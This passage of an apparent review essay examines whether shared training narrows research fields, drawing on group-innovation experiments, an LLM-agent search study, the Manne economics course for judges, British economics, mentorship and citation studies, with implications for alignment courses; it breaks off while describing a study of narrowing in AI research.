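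In Montpellier, 144 students worked in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each of 72 trials, a player combined three ingredients and received a score. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations, one of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another of which unlocked B1. Combinations with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To reach the fourth level, a player had to combine A3 with B3, so someone in the group had to have followed each path.

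In 12 groups, everyone saw all the other members' remedies after every trial. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 trials. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

| Ingredient discovered | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

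All seven partly connected groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. Twelve groups per condition is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the condition made no difference, all seven successes would occur in the same condition only about once in 220 experiments.

The fully connected groups got stuck because their members quickly copied success. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. Remedies further along a path scored so much higher that anyone who went back to try the other path would have lost points for some time. On average, these groups produced their best remedy after 35 trials, about halfway through the game. They had been ahead until then, so a game half as long would probably have favoured them.

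Keeping the pairs apart did not guarantee variety. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs followed the same path and had nothing to combine. Chance alone would produce about that many, because three pairs choosing at random between two paths all choose the same one a quarter of the time. But if the players had all read a text that made each pair 90% likely to start with A, all three pairs would follow the same path 73% of the time, even though they had never seen each other's work.

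Contact can also reduce variety if it comes too early. In two other groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs switched when they saw the others' scores, and each group ended up with a single path. An unorthodox research direction could disappear for the same reason if people compare it with an established one before it has had time to develop.

Derex and Boyd expect isolation to be more harmful outside the laboratory. Players in their game could learn a new combination just by seeing it, whereas small groups working on real technologies can lose skills and tend to innovate more slowly. An alignment approach with only five researchers might lose much of its know-how if two of them left.

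### Constant and occasional contact

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Each map had 25 cities, and players had 17 attempts at each. Members of some groups saw each other's latest routes in every round, members of others saw them in every third round, and the rest never saw them.

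| | Constant contact | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a player was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those rounds from which the player improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Constant contact reduced the variety of routes and made the group less likely to find the shortest one. Adjusted for the map and the players' ability, the odds of finding it were about 2.5 times as high with occasional contact as with constant contact. The difference in those odds between occasional contact and none could be due to chance. But the average route was clearly worse without contact, because weaker players had nobody to learn from. Groups with occasional contact had both a good average route and a good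 chance of finding the shortest one.

The last two rows help explain this. A player counts as close to the shortest route if they had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and nobody in the group had found it yet. Players in constant contact often got close but seldom improved from there. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all rounds in which a player was close and then improved, which was about 0.5% with constant contact, 0.9% with occasional contact and 0.6% with none.

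Occasional contact helped even the leading players. They improved most in rounds when they could see the others' routes, although none was better than their own. The worse routes contained correct legs that the leaders had missed. Researchers may likewise learn from an approach they consider inferior, if it has parts they can borrow. Bernstein and colleagues do not expect this benefit in problems where even very similar solutions can differ greatly in quality, because a borrowed part would be of little use there.

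In this experiment, the breaks between contact helped because people spent them trying different things. A course with weekly discussions also has breaks, but participants who spend them reading the same texts may come back with much the same ideas.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments used different tasks. Efficient networks did better on a map where players could move anywhere, while partly connected groups did better when progress depended on combining two paths that took time to develop. Alignment research could resemble either task. If agent foundations can help interpretability researchers decide what to look for inside a neural network, both lines of work need to get far enough to be combined. If one approach is enough, a field that has chosen badly can still switch, although retraining researchers takes much longer than choosing a new position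 on a map.

How people copy also matters. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a data science competition in which they gave the same problem to a team with an efficient network and a team with an inefficient one. They report that the teams with inefficient networks won every trial, on both their best solution and their average. Part of the reason may be that players could copy a neighbour's solution only if it was better than their own. Copying therefore always drew them towards solutions that were already ahead, whereas the imprecise copying in Mason and Watts's game preserved some variety.

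*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that inefficient networks did better when people copied the group member with the highest score, while efficient networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. Walker's account of the model by Fang and colleagues suggests the opposite, since separate groups lost their advantage in it when people copied their best contact. The copying rule matters in both models, but its effect evidently depends on their other features. Alignment approaches have no common score, so researchers can copy only the most common approach or the people they most admire.

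People can also work on a solution together instead of copying it. In the *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) model, inefficient networks did better when people mostly copied, and highly connected ones did better when people mostly collaborated. When members only copied, the group often did worse than the same people would have done alone. If this holds for research, the effect of a course's discussion groups depends on how participants use them. Close contact may help a group that works through an open problem together, but it may not help one whose members all adopt the facilitator's view.

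How people are paid also affects how much they explore. Derex and Boyd paid players according to their total score, so every failed experiment cost them money. Bernstein and colleagues paid 50 cents for each round in which a player found the shortest route and nothing for a near miss, so a player with a mediocre route had nothing to lose by trying a new one. Researchers usually need results along the way to get their next job or grant, which is closer to payment by total score. They also have much more at stake, so they may explore less than either set of players.

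### Starting from the same place

A syllabus also gives everyone the same examples before they begin their own work. Designers who see an example may copy its features, including its faults, into their own designs. This is called design fixation. Experimenters can measure it by showing an example to half the designers and comparing the two groups' designs. Alignment newcomers who have studied the same few experiments might similarly propose projects with the same structure without considering other structures.

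Bernstein and colleagues also tested the influence of a person's own earlier work. In a second set of trials, players could see their best route so far and reload it with one click. Their routes improved on average, but they tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes. The advantage of breaks disappeared, and groups found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials whatever contact they had. Keeping a good solution at hand seems to discourage people from looking for a very different one. Since the solution was the player's own, the experiment can't show whether an example from a respected researcher would have a stronger effect.

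Bernstein and colleagues also cite earlier brainstorming research in which people produced fewer and worse ideas if they shared them early. This suggests that it matters whether course participants write down their own ideas before or after seeing everyone else's.

He and colleagues tested the effect of a shared starting point more directly, using AI agents. They placed 16 copies of an OpenAI model in the networks from Mason and Watts's experiment and had them search new maps for 15 rounds. Each agent was told that it was part of a network and was shown its neighbours' results. With the default instructions, the agents made 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses at the exact centre of the map.

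The centre of the map is a reasonable first guess for a single searcher, but 16 agents who all choose it learn no more than one would. On the hardest maps, only about 5% of positions had a payoff of 80 or more, so one random guess has about a 5% chance of hitting such a position, while 16 independent random guesses have about a 56% chance of hitting at least one.

In another set of games, He and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first position at random.

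| | Default start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 out of 100 | 25–54% | 62–76% |
| Effect of a more efficient network | None detected | Higher average payoff |

The ranges cover maps of different difficulty. The extra sentence raised the average payoff by 9.44 points over the whole game, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. In the last round, it still raised the average by 6.5 points. The network probably made little difference after the default start because the agents had almost nothing to learn from each other at first.

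By the last round, the agents in both kinds of group were only two or three positions apart on average. Measuring variety only at that point would have shown no difference between the two kinds of group, although the groups with random starts had searched more widely and found better positions. A single survey of alignment researchers could miss narrowing in the same way.

Even with random starts, the agents did worse than simple search programs that had the same information and an explicit rule for exploring. Those programs found a payoff of at least 99 in 91% to 99% of games. The agents copied their neighbours more often than the programs or the human players did, but their copying was less closely related to their scores. Varied starting points therefore did not make up for the agents' poor use of what others had found.

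The agents are an extreme case of common training, because they were copies of one model with almost identical instructions. The human players in Mason and Watts's games began about 43 positions apart on average, not far below the 52 expected from random choices. A course is unlikely to make people as similar as copies of a model. Random choice is also a more practical remedy in a game, where it uses one turn out of 15, than in research, where a project chosen at random could waste a year.

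People who get their ideas from the same AI assistant may come closer to this extreme. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews evidence that post-training, the stage that makes a language model more helpful and safe, also makes its output less varied. Adjusting how the model picks its words does not restore the variety. Course participants who ask the same assistant for project ideas might each get a better idea than they would have had alone, but end up with fewer different ideas as a class.

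An experiment on AI assistance therefore needs to measure the quality of individual ideas separately from the variety of the whole set. In an invented example, five people each have a 30% chance of thinking of a good project alone. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one is good is 83%. If all five instead take the same suggestion from an assistant, and it has a 50% chance of being good, each person's chance rises but the group's falls to 50%. Five independent suggestions of the same quality would raise the group's chance to 97%.

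## Effects of training in law, economics and science mentoring

Players in an hour-long game have little at stake, so the group experiments can't show whether a course changes the decisions people make at work. A short economics course for American judges provides better evidence. Henry Manne, an early leader of the law-and-economics movement, started the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. It taught judges to think about legal questions in terms of incentives, costs and benefits, which was then a fringe approach to law. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

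### The course and the comparison

The course lasted two to three weeks. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid, mostly with money from corporations and pro-business foundations. A *New York Times* reporter described classes six days a week, from nine in the morning until sometimes after ten at night.

The lecturers included economists of different political views, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists topics far from their specialities. Samuelson, for example, usually lectured on personal investment. Priest remarked that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". A list of speakers or readings can therefore look balanced even when only one side gets to make its case.

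Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, matched the attendance records to about 200,000 appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. They compared judges who attended in different years, rather than attendees with judges who never attended, because those two groups already differed before the course and were changing at different rates.

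Suppose a judge votes against a government agency in 40% of cases before the course and 60% afterwards. Over the same years, colleagues on the same court who attended at another time go from 45% to 50%. The judge's rate rises by 20 points and the colleagues' by 5, so the estimated effect of the course is 15 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between judges and any change that affected the whole court.

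Comparing judges before and after the course gives the wrong answer if they signed up when their views were already changing. The admission rules made this less likely. Places went to whoever applied first, and from 1977 to the late 1980s there were more applicants than places. Late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course were not hearing different kinds of cases from those who hadn't.

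### What changed after the course

| Outcome | Estimated change after attending | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations within six years | Close to zero when all later years are included |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 percentage points | In some versions of the analysis, votes were already shifting before the course |
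| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points | An earlier trend is possible here too |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | The estimate depends more on the statistical method |

The language measure scores how close an opinion's wording is to a list of terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". After the course, judges used more economic concepts but no more statistical vocabulary, although the course included statistics. They seem to have learned a way of framing questions more than a set of techniques. If this is narrowing, it is narrowing through shared beliefs, as described earlier for alignment courses.

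The result for sentencing is surprising because the course did not emphasise criminal law, and economics doesn't clearly favour longer sentences. Economists recommend severe penalties as a deterrent, but they also count what prison costs taxpayers and the harm it does to prisoners' families. Judges apparently took a general idea from the course and applied it to a subject it had barely covered. An alignment course might similarly affect what participants think of an approach that none of its readings mention.

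The rise in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes and could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect the smaller rise with lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. But the estimates for drug crimes and other crimes are so imprecise that the difference between them could also be due to chance.

The effect on language was larger before 1987, at about half a standard deviation, and in those years it didn't fade. Later, judges could pick up economic reasoning at law school or from other judges' opinions, so the course added less. If alignment courses work the same way, they will most influence participants' views of approaches rarely discussed elsewhere. A session on agent foundations might change more minds than another session on learning from human feedback.

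The lectures may not have caused all of these effects. The centre that ran the course kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and some went on to its advanced courses. Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Judges who had attended at some point also hired more clerks from George Mason University, the centre's later home. BlueDot's introductions to employers and fellowship leads could have similar effects, and a study that only compared people before and after a course would not separate these from the effects of the teaching.

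It is less clear whether such effects reach people who did not attend. A 2017 draft by Ash and colleagues reported that judges used more economic language after working with colleagues who had taken the course, but the later version found little evidence that the effect spread.

### How far the judges resemble alignment newcomers

Federal judges can keep their posts for life, so they had little need to please their teachers. They also had years of legal training. If two or three weeks of teaching changed how they decided cases, an alignment course could have more influence on newcomers who have few opinions about the field and hope to get a job in it.

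However, the judges' course was much longer than the 2021 alignment course, which took about 24 hours. It also promoted one school of thought, whereas alignment courses introduce several approaches and have participants criticise them.

Researchers also choose what to work on, whereas judges have to rule on the cases that come to them. Ash and colleagues found that the course did not lead judges to take on more economics cases. Their study shows that a course can change how professionals answer a question, but it can't show whether a course changes which questions they choose, and narrowing is mostly about that choice.

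A course can also change how the average judge reasons without reducing variety. Suppose 10% of judges reason mainly in economic terms and 90% in traditional ones. The effective number of approaches is then about 1.2. If a course raises the economic share to 50%, the effective number rises to 2, and it falls back to 1.2 only if the share reaches 90%. Economic reasoning was initially unorthodox in law, so Manne's course probably made judicial reasoning more varied at first. The same kind of teaching could narrow alignment research if it promotes the approaches most people already pursue, or broaden it if it promotes neglected ones.

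The judges' course also suggests a way to measure the effect of an alignment course. If a course had more suitable applicants than places and offered the later applicants a place in the next round, researchers could compare what the two groups worked on before the second group started.

### Economics students

Economics is the standard example of a discipline with a uniform core. The economist David Colander repeatedly surveyed graduate students, mostly at a few leading American programmes. Coyle, an economist who reviewed his book *The Making of an Economist, Redux*, wrote that these programmes' core curriculum had shaped what students learn almost everywhere.

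In *The Making of Canadian Economists*, Grubel (1991) surveyed 155 graduate students in Canada. Students at different universities held very similar views on price theory, which covers how markets set prices, but differed widely on other matters. On fundamental propositions in economics, they agreed more with American graduate students than with professional economists in either country. If national conditions or professional work were the main influence, we would expect Canadian students to agree most with Canadian professionals. Similar courses in the two countries could explain the pattern, but so could age, since both groups of students belonged to the same generation.

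Uniformity among the leading economics programmes may not extend to the whole discipline. Colander and colleagues later surveyed American programmes outside that group. Economic Logic's *What do economics graduate students* (2009), a blog post about the survey, reports that these students were more likely to have chosen a university for its location than for its prestige, and that they seemed interested in a wider range of fields. A survey of alignment that covered only the best-known fellowships could likewise miss variety elsewhere.

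None of these surveys can separate the effect of training from the effect of who enrols. The same problem affects the long debate about whether studying economics makes students selfish. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* describes a Swiss study of more than 28,000 students, in which 62% of economics students and 69% of other students had ever donated to support needy students. Among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, the figures were 71% and 75%, so more than half of the seven-point gap existed before any teaching. The rest could come from the teaching, or from differences in who stayed at university and for how long.

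Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, used the same kind of comparison as the study of judges. They ran experiments to measure how far each student departed from self-interest before and after a semester of intermediate microeconomics. They found no discernible effect on self-interest, or on how selfish the students expected others to be, in any of four courses with different content. One reason to expect an effect was that such courses usually assume that people pursue their own interests, which students might come to see as normal. The students' policy opinions also hardly changed, except that they may have become slightly less opposed to very restrictive immigration policies.

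These students all attended one American university. Most people on an intermediate course have already taken an introductory one, so any earlier effect would not show up. Ash and colleagues cite two studies that did find effects. In one, a brief economics lesson changed how people behaved in games about sharing and contributing. The other examined a Chinese curriculum reform that the authorities introduced in different places at different times. The reform made students more sceptical of free markets, as the authorities had intended.

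The results may differ because a course changes people's professional reasoning more easily than their values. Judges looked to economics for help with difficult cases, whereas students had no particular reason to let a lesson on supply and demand change how generous they were. Choosing between alignment approaches is closer to a professional judgement, so the study of judges is probably the better guide. But this distinction is tentative, because the Chinese reform changed political opinions, and the students there were younger and had less choice about what they learned.

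### How British economics lost its minority schools

A discipline can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind, if people with unusual views stop getting jobs in it. Lee, Pham and Gu (2012) argue in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics* that this happened in Britain. They studied the decline of heterodox economics, which covers schools outside the mainstream. Some of these schools hold that economies generate financial crises without an outside shock.

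From 1986 the government based a growing share of universities' research money on ratings of each department. By 1992 more than 90% of the money depended on these ratings. Panels of academics read a selection of each department's publications and judged their quality. In economics, the Royal Economic Society collected nominations for the panel from heads of departments and passed on a list of names. Over four assessments, 28 of the 30 economists who served on the panel were mainstream.

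Lee and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Departments needed high ratings to get money, so they tried to work out what the panel valued. Many believed that it favoured 27 mainstream journals on a list published by the economist Diamond in 1989. They hired and promoted people who published in those journals, which brought better ratings and more money. The departments that did well then supplied many of the next panel's members, who held the same view of good work.

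| | 1992 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities that submitted work to the economics panel | 46 | 28 |
| Journal articles, as a share of all submitted work | 53% | 91% |
| Articles in the 27 journals, as a share of all submitted work | 18% | 39% |
| Heterodox work, as a share of all submitted work | 3.2% | 1% |

About 70 universities taught economics throughout this period, so many departments kept teaching after they stopped competing for research money. The discipline became steeply hierarchical. Thirteen leading departments received over 70% of the research money after 1996 and taught about half of the research students. By 2012, nine of the thirteen employed no heterodox economists.

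If mainstream and heterodox economics each count as one approach, the effective number of approaches fell only from 1.07 to 1.02, even though the heterodox share fell by more than two thirds.

Lee was a heterodox economist, as Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'* (2013) points out, and the paper is openly partisan, even likening the treatment of heterodox economists to cultural genocide. Its counts of submissions and staff are more useful than its language, but they don't show what caused the decline of heterodox economics. A department's rating in 2008 had a correlation of 0.88 with its share of articles in the 27 journals. The panel may have rewarded publication in those journals, or departments doing better research may also have published in better journals. The paper also doesn't compare Britain with a country that had no such assessment, so heterodox economics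 might have declined anyway. LSE's *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021), a blog post about the 2014 assessment, presents later findings that fit the paper's account, but agreement between critics of the system doesn't establish the cause.

### What the curriculum contributed

Teaching did become more uniform in Britain. In a 1994 survey, ten of the leading departments included something other than mainstream economics in the aims of their courses. In a review six years later, none did. Among the other departments there was little change, from 15 out of 42 to 14 out of 43. In 2000 a national statement of what economics students should know appeared, and heterodox economists complained that it recognised only one kind of economics. (Some people noted in reply that its drafters had included heterodox economists and had meant it to be inclusive.)

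Departments had changed their hiring eight years before the national statement. More than 80% of the people they appointed just after the 1992 assessment were mainstream economists. A 2003 survey found that departments whose staff were all mainstream taught almost only mainstream economics, while those with some heterodox staff taught a wider range. A department that had stopped hiring heterodox economists would have had nobody to teach a broader syllabus.

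Staff movements also suggest that jobs mattered more than persuasion. Between 1996 and 2012, the number of heterodox economists fell by 70% in economics departments with a research rating, stayed the same in those without one, and rose by nearly 240% in departments of other subjects. Many of these economists submitted their work to the business and management panel instead. They still disagreed with the mainstream and continued their research, but fewer economics students would meet them. Counting approaches only within economics would therefore overstate how much research had disappeared.

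A curriculum can still contribute to narrowing later, by training future staff. If half of all research students train in departments that teach one approach, most candidates for future posts will know only that approach, and a department that wanted to hire someone different would struggle to find anyone. So the curriculum may have done little to start the narrowing, but it may make it hard to reverse. The Canadian survey fits this account, since students there shared many beliefs without being subject to the British assessment.

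Alignment has no national panel ranking its research groups, and people can post their work online without a journal. But funders and fellowship selectors decide who can afford to stay in the field, so they hold some of the power that the panel had in Britain. If they favour the same few approaches, adding a neglected approach to the syllabus will produce people who know about it but can't find work on it. A fall in the number of people pursuing an approach would then look like an effect of the course when it was caused by a lack of jobs.

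### Did economists converge on better methods?

Economists who defend the mainstream can reply that a science should drop approaches that don't work. Physics departments don't hire people who believe the Earth is flat, and some mainstream economists have compared heterodox economics to that belief. On this view, the common core reflects what economists have learned, and a fall in variety results from progress.

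Citation counts offer weak support. *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* looked at 450 highly cited economics articles from around the world in each of two assessment periods. British economists produced 45 of them (10%) in 2001–2008 and 54 (12%) in 2008–2014. The nine-article difference could easily be chance. Citation counts also can't show that the mainstream deserved to become dominant, because a school that makes up most of the discipline will supply most of the citations.

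A fairer test would use a standard that neither side controls, and the judges' course comes close to providing one. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Baye and Wright, who found that judges with economics training were less likely to have their antitrust decisions appealed. The training may have helped them get complicated cases right, but shared training would reduce appeals even if it made no decision more accurate, because a losing side has less reason to appeal if the next judges are likely to reason in the same way. By the late 1990s, about half of all appeals went to a panel that included someone who had taken Manne's course. Citations are no more encouraging, since later judges did not cite a judge's opinions more often after that judge had attended.

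Critics of mainstream economics argue that a more varied discipline would have been less likely to miss the 2008 financial crisis. This is plausible, because some heterodox schools had long treated instability as a normal feature of finance. But a school that expects crises will sometimes be right whatever its merits, so judging its record also requires knowing how often its members predicted crises that never came. Alignment researchers can't yet make even this kind of check, because the much more capable systems they worry about don't exist.

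### Mentors and their students

After a course, many newcomers learn from a mentor, who could pass on a single approach as effectively as any syllabus. Studies of scientific careers suggest that students can be mentored well without copying their mentor. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* cites earlier research in which the most successful students worked on different topics from their mentor's.

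A mentor's influence on success seems large. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* compared the students of future prizewinners with their peers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win a prize, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. These outcomes are rare, so most of the prizewinners' students still did not achieve them. If one in 200 peers won a prize, for example, two to four in 200 of the prizewinners' students would. The study's models accounted for 34–44% of the variation in students' success, but that includes variation explained by every factor in the models, not just mentoring.

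Studying mentors who had not yet won their prizes is useful because students can't have chosen them for the prize. Matching each student with a similar student of a similar mentor also removes recorded differences, such as field or publication history, but not unrecorded ones. An exceptional mentor may recognise promising students whom others overlook, and a mentor who later wins a prize can nominate former students for one. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* reports that prizes have become concentrated among a fairly small network of elite scientists and their students.

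It is harder still to conclude that students succeed because they leave their mentor's topic. Success may come first, since someone with a secure post is freer to choose a new subject. People who leave and fail may also vanish from the data. In an invented example, 100 students stay with their mentor's topic and 100 leave it:

| | Stayed with the topic | Left the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
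| Still in research ten years later | 80 | 40 |
| Became highly successful | 8 | 6 |
| Success rate among those still in research | 10% | 15% |
| Success rate among all who started | 8% | 6% |

A study that sampled only working scientists would find that leaving the topic is associated with success, even though a student choosing a topic would have had a better chance of success by staying. The six who succeeded on new topics might be worth more to the field than the eight who succeeded on old ones, but the students bore the risk.

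*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, measuring success by how many doctoral students each scientist later supervised. Scientists who had several supervisors did better on this measure than those who had one. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. Wuestman and colleagues' explanation is that attempts to combine unrelated knowledge often fail but occasionally produce something new. In March's contest model, such variability helps when only the best result counts.

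People can also learn different ideas from successive mentors. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had both a doctoral mentor and a later postdoctoral one. Those who combined their two mentors' ideas were more likely to succeed, and the postdoctoral mentor mattered more. If alignment is similar, a first mentor need not determine the approach of a newcomer who later works with someone who thinks differently. However, a fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate, and someone hired by their first mentor's group may never have a second mentor.

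Both databases are also biased against approaches with few posts, which matters for unorthodox directions. A scientist can supervise doctoral students only with a post at a university that takes them, and a researcher can have a postdoctoral mentor only if someone in the field has money to hire. An approach with few posts will therefore produce few people who count as successful in such data, however good its ideas are.

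## Publication records of fields that narrowed

Career data follow one person at a time, so researchers count papers and citations to see where a whole field puts its attention. The largest counts cover tens of millions of papers from fields that train people in very different ways, so they help show whether a field can narrow for reasons other than training.

### Attention in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, to see what happens as a field publishes more papers each year. One measure was the correlation between the order of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and their order in the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same. Another was disruption, which is positive if later papers that cite a given paper mostly don't cite the older work it drew on,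 and negative if they mostly do.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of the top 50 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers with positive disruption | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Under a year |

In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the bottom half fell from 44% to just over 20%.

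Chu and Evans think overload explains this. Readers who can't keep up judge where a new paper fits by its relation to famous ones, so authors present their work as extending those. New ideas also arrive so fast that they crowd each other out before any can spread. A good paper can gain readers slowly in a small field, but in a very large one it seems to become famous quickly or not at all.

Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on its best work for good reasons. Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. When they compared each subject with itself and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, well short of the 0.49 in the table. Size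 still matters after this adjustment, but other factors account for much of the raw difference.

Concentrated citations are also an uncertain guide to how varied a field's approaches are. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that nobody would call the field stagnant. Biologists with rival theories can all use the same protein test. Similarly, alignment researchers who disagree about most things may all cite the same paper on human feedback, some to criticise it.

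*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that, across the literature as a whole, citations became more evenly spread over that period and a falling share of papers went uncited. This counts against any general claim that science is narrowing, but it need not contradict Chu and Evans, who compared fields of different sizes.

### When a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of eminent scientists to test the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Such a death changes who leads a subfield but not what its members learned as students.

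Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then used software that compares the wording and subject keywords of articles to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. For comparison, they matched these subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. The software did not use citations or co-authorship, which is important because both might change after a death.

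After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase from non-collaborators at 8.6%. These newcomers mostly came from other fields. They drew on a different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

The increase is relative to the comparison subfields. Activity in both groups of subfields typically peaked about two years before the death and then declined, so the deaths did not usually start a boom. Non-collaborators' output declined more slowly where a leader had died.

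The scientists who died do not seem to have kept rivals out by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1% of them sat on a grant-review panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this research. Most of the new entry occurred where the scientist had been especially accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous person. But entry was weaker where surviving collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. It also appeared weaker in close-knit subfields and in those that had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

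More citations don't prove that the outsiders' ideas were better, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure. In alignment, a few well-known people and laboratories lead many of the approaches, so a similar reluctance is plausible. The new ideas came mainly from people who had learned another field, whereas Planck expected them to come from a new generation within the old one. This difference matters for training because, if outsiders usually enter alignment through the common course, they may arrive with less of their own literature in mind.

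### Whether centralised communities get things right

Concentration would do less harm if communities centred on a few people still reached accurate conclusions. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. They compared each claim with results from a large American programme of automated experiments on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the direction of the effect matched, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

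For each claim, Danchev and colleagues measured how unequally its papers were distributed among authors. This measure is high if a few people appear on most of the papers. They also measured how much the papers differed in their authors, methods and citations of earlier work. In the 2018 preprint, they report that the odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. If a claim from one of the least centralised communities had a 70% chance of replicating, for example, a claim from one of the most centralised would have about a 46% chance.

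Agreement between papers that shared authors was weak evidence for a claim. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% if they didn't. Widely supported claims generally replicated more often than claims with little support, but wide support from a highly centralised community predicted replication no better than a single paper did.

Overlap in the papers' references is the measure closest to a shared reading list. Claims replicated more often when the papers behind them cited different earlier work. However, this advantage largely disappeared when Danchev and colleagues analysed all the measures together, and centralisation and the amount of support were the main predictors of replication. They suggest that centralised academic training may be part of the reason, but they had no data on training.

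This analysis used only 2,493 of the claims, because 89% of the full set each rested on a single paper and many of the automated experiments gave no clear direction. Centralised groups may also study harder questions. A claim about one gene is also much smaller than a claim about a whole approach to alignment, which automated experiments cannot settle.

### Cautious choices

A field can also narrow because its researchers each make sensible career decisions. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, treated biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, with experiments gradually revealing the links. They used millions of articles published over 30 years to infer how scientists choose their next experiment.

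Scientists mostly stayed close to central molecules that were already important. Rzhetsky and colleagues conclude that this probably helps careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where riskier experiments and less repetition would reveal the network faster. Caution slows discovery less early in a field, when there is still plenty to find near the well-known molecules.

The conclusion depends on measuring progress by how fast researchers discover the network. A link between two obscure molecules may be useless, while the tenth study of an important one may lead to a treatment. Repeating studies also catches errors when independent teams do it, as the work on drugs and genes shows.

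Other studies have also found that researchers favor familiar topics. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) reports that new discoveries tend to combine facts that are already close together in the literature. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that biologists neglect promising genes even when they have the technology to study them. They list grants, the supply of laboratory materials, the career prospects of junior researchers and training agendas as possible reasons. Training may well contribute, but these data can't show how much.

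### Did AI research narrow?

Most alignment researchers study machine learning systems, and machine learning has itself gone through a well-known change. In the 1980s many AI researchers wrote explicit rules into their programs. They later turned to statistical methods that learn from data, and in the 2010s to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to deep learning from December 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set a breakthrough score on an image recognition test.

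Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of narrowing in papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. A program sorted the AI papers into 557 usable topics according to which words appeared together. They then measured diversity in three ways:

- *Balance* is how evenly the papers are spread over topics. One version uses the sum of squared shares, as the effective number of approaches does.
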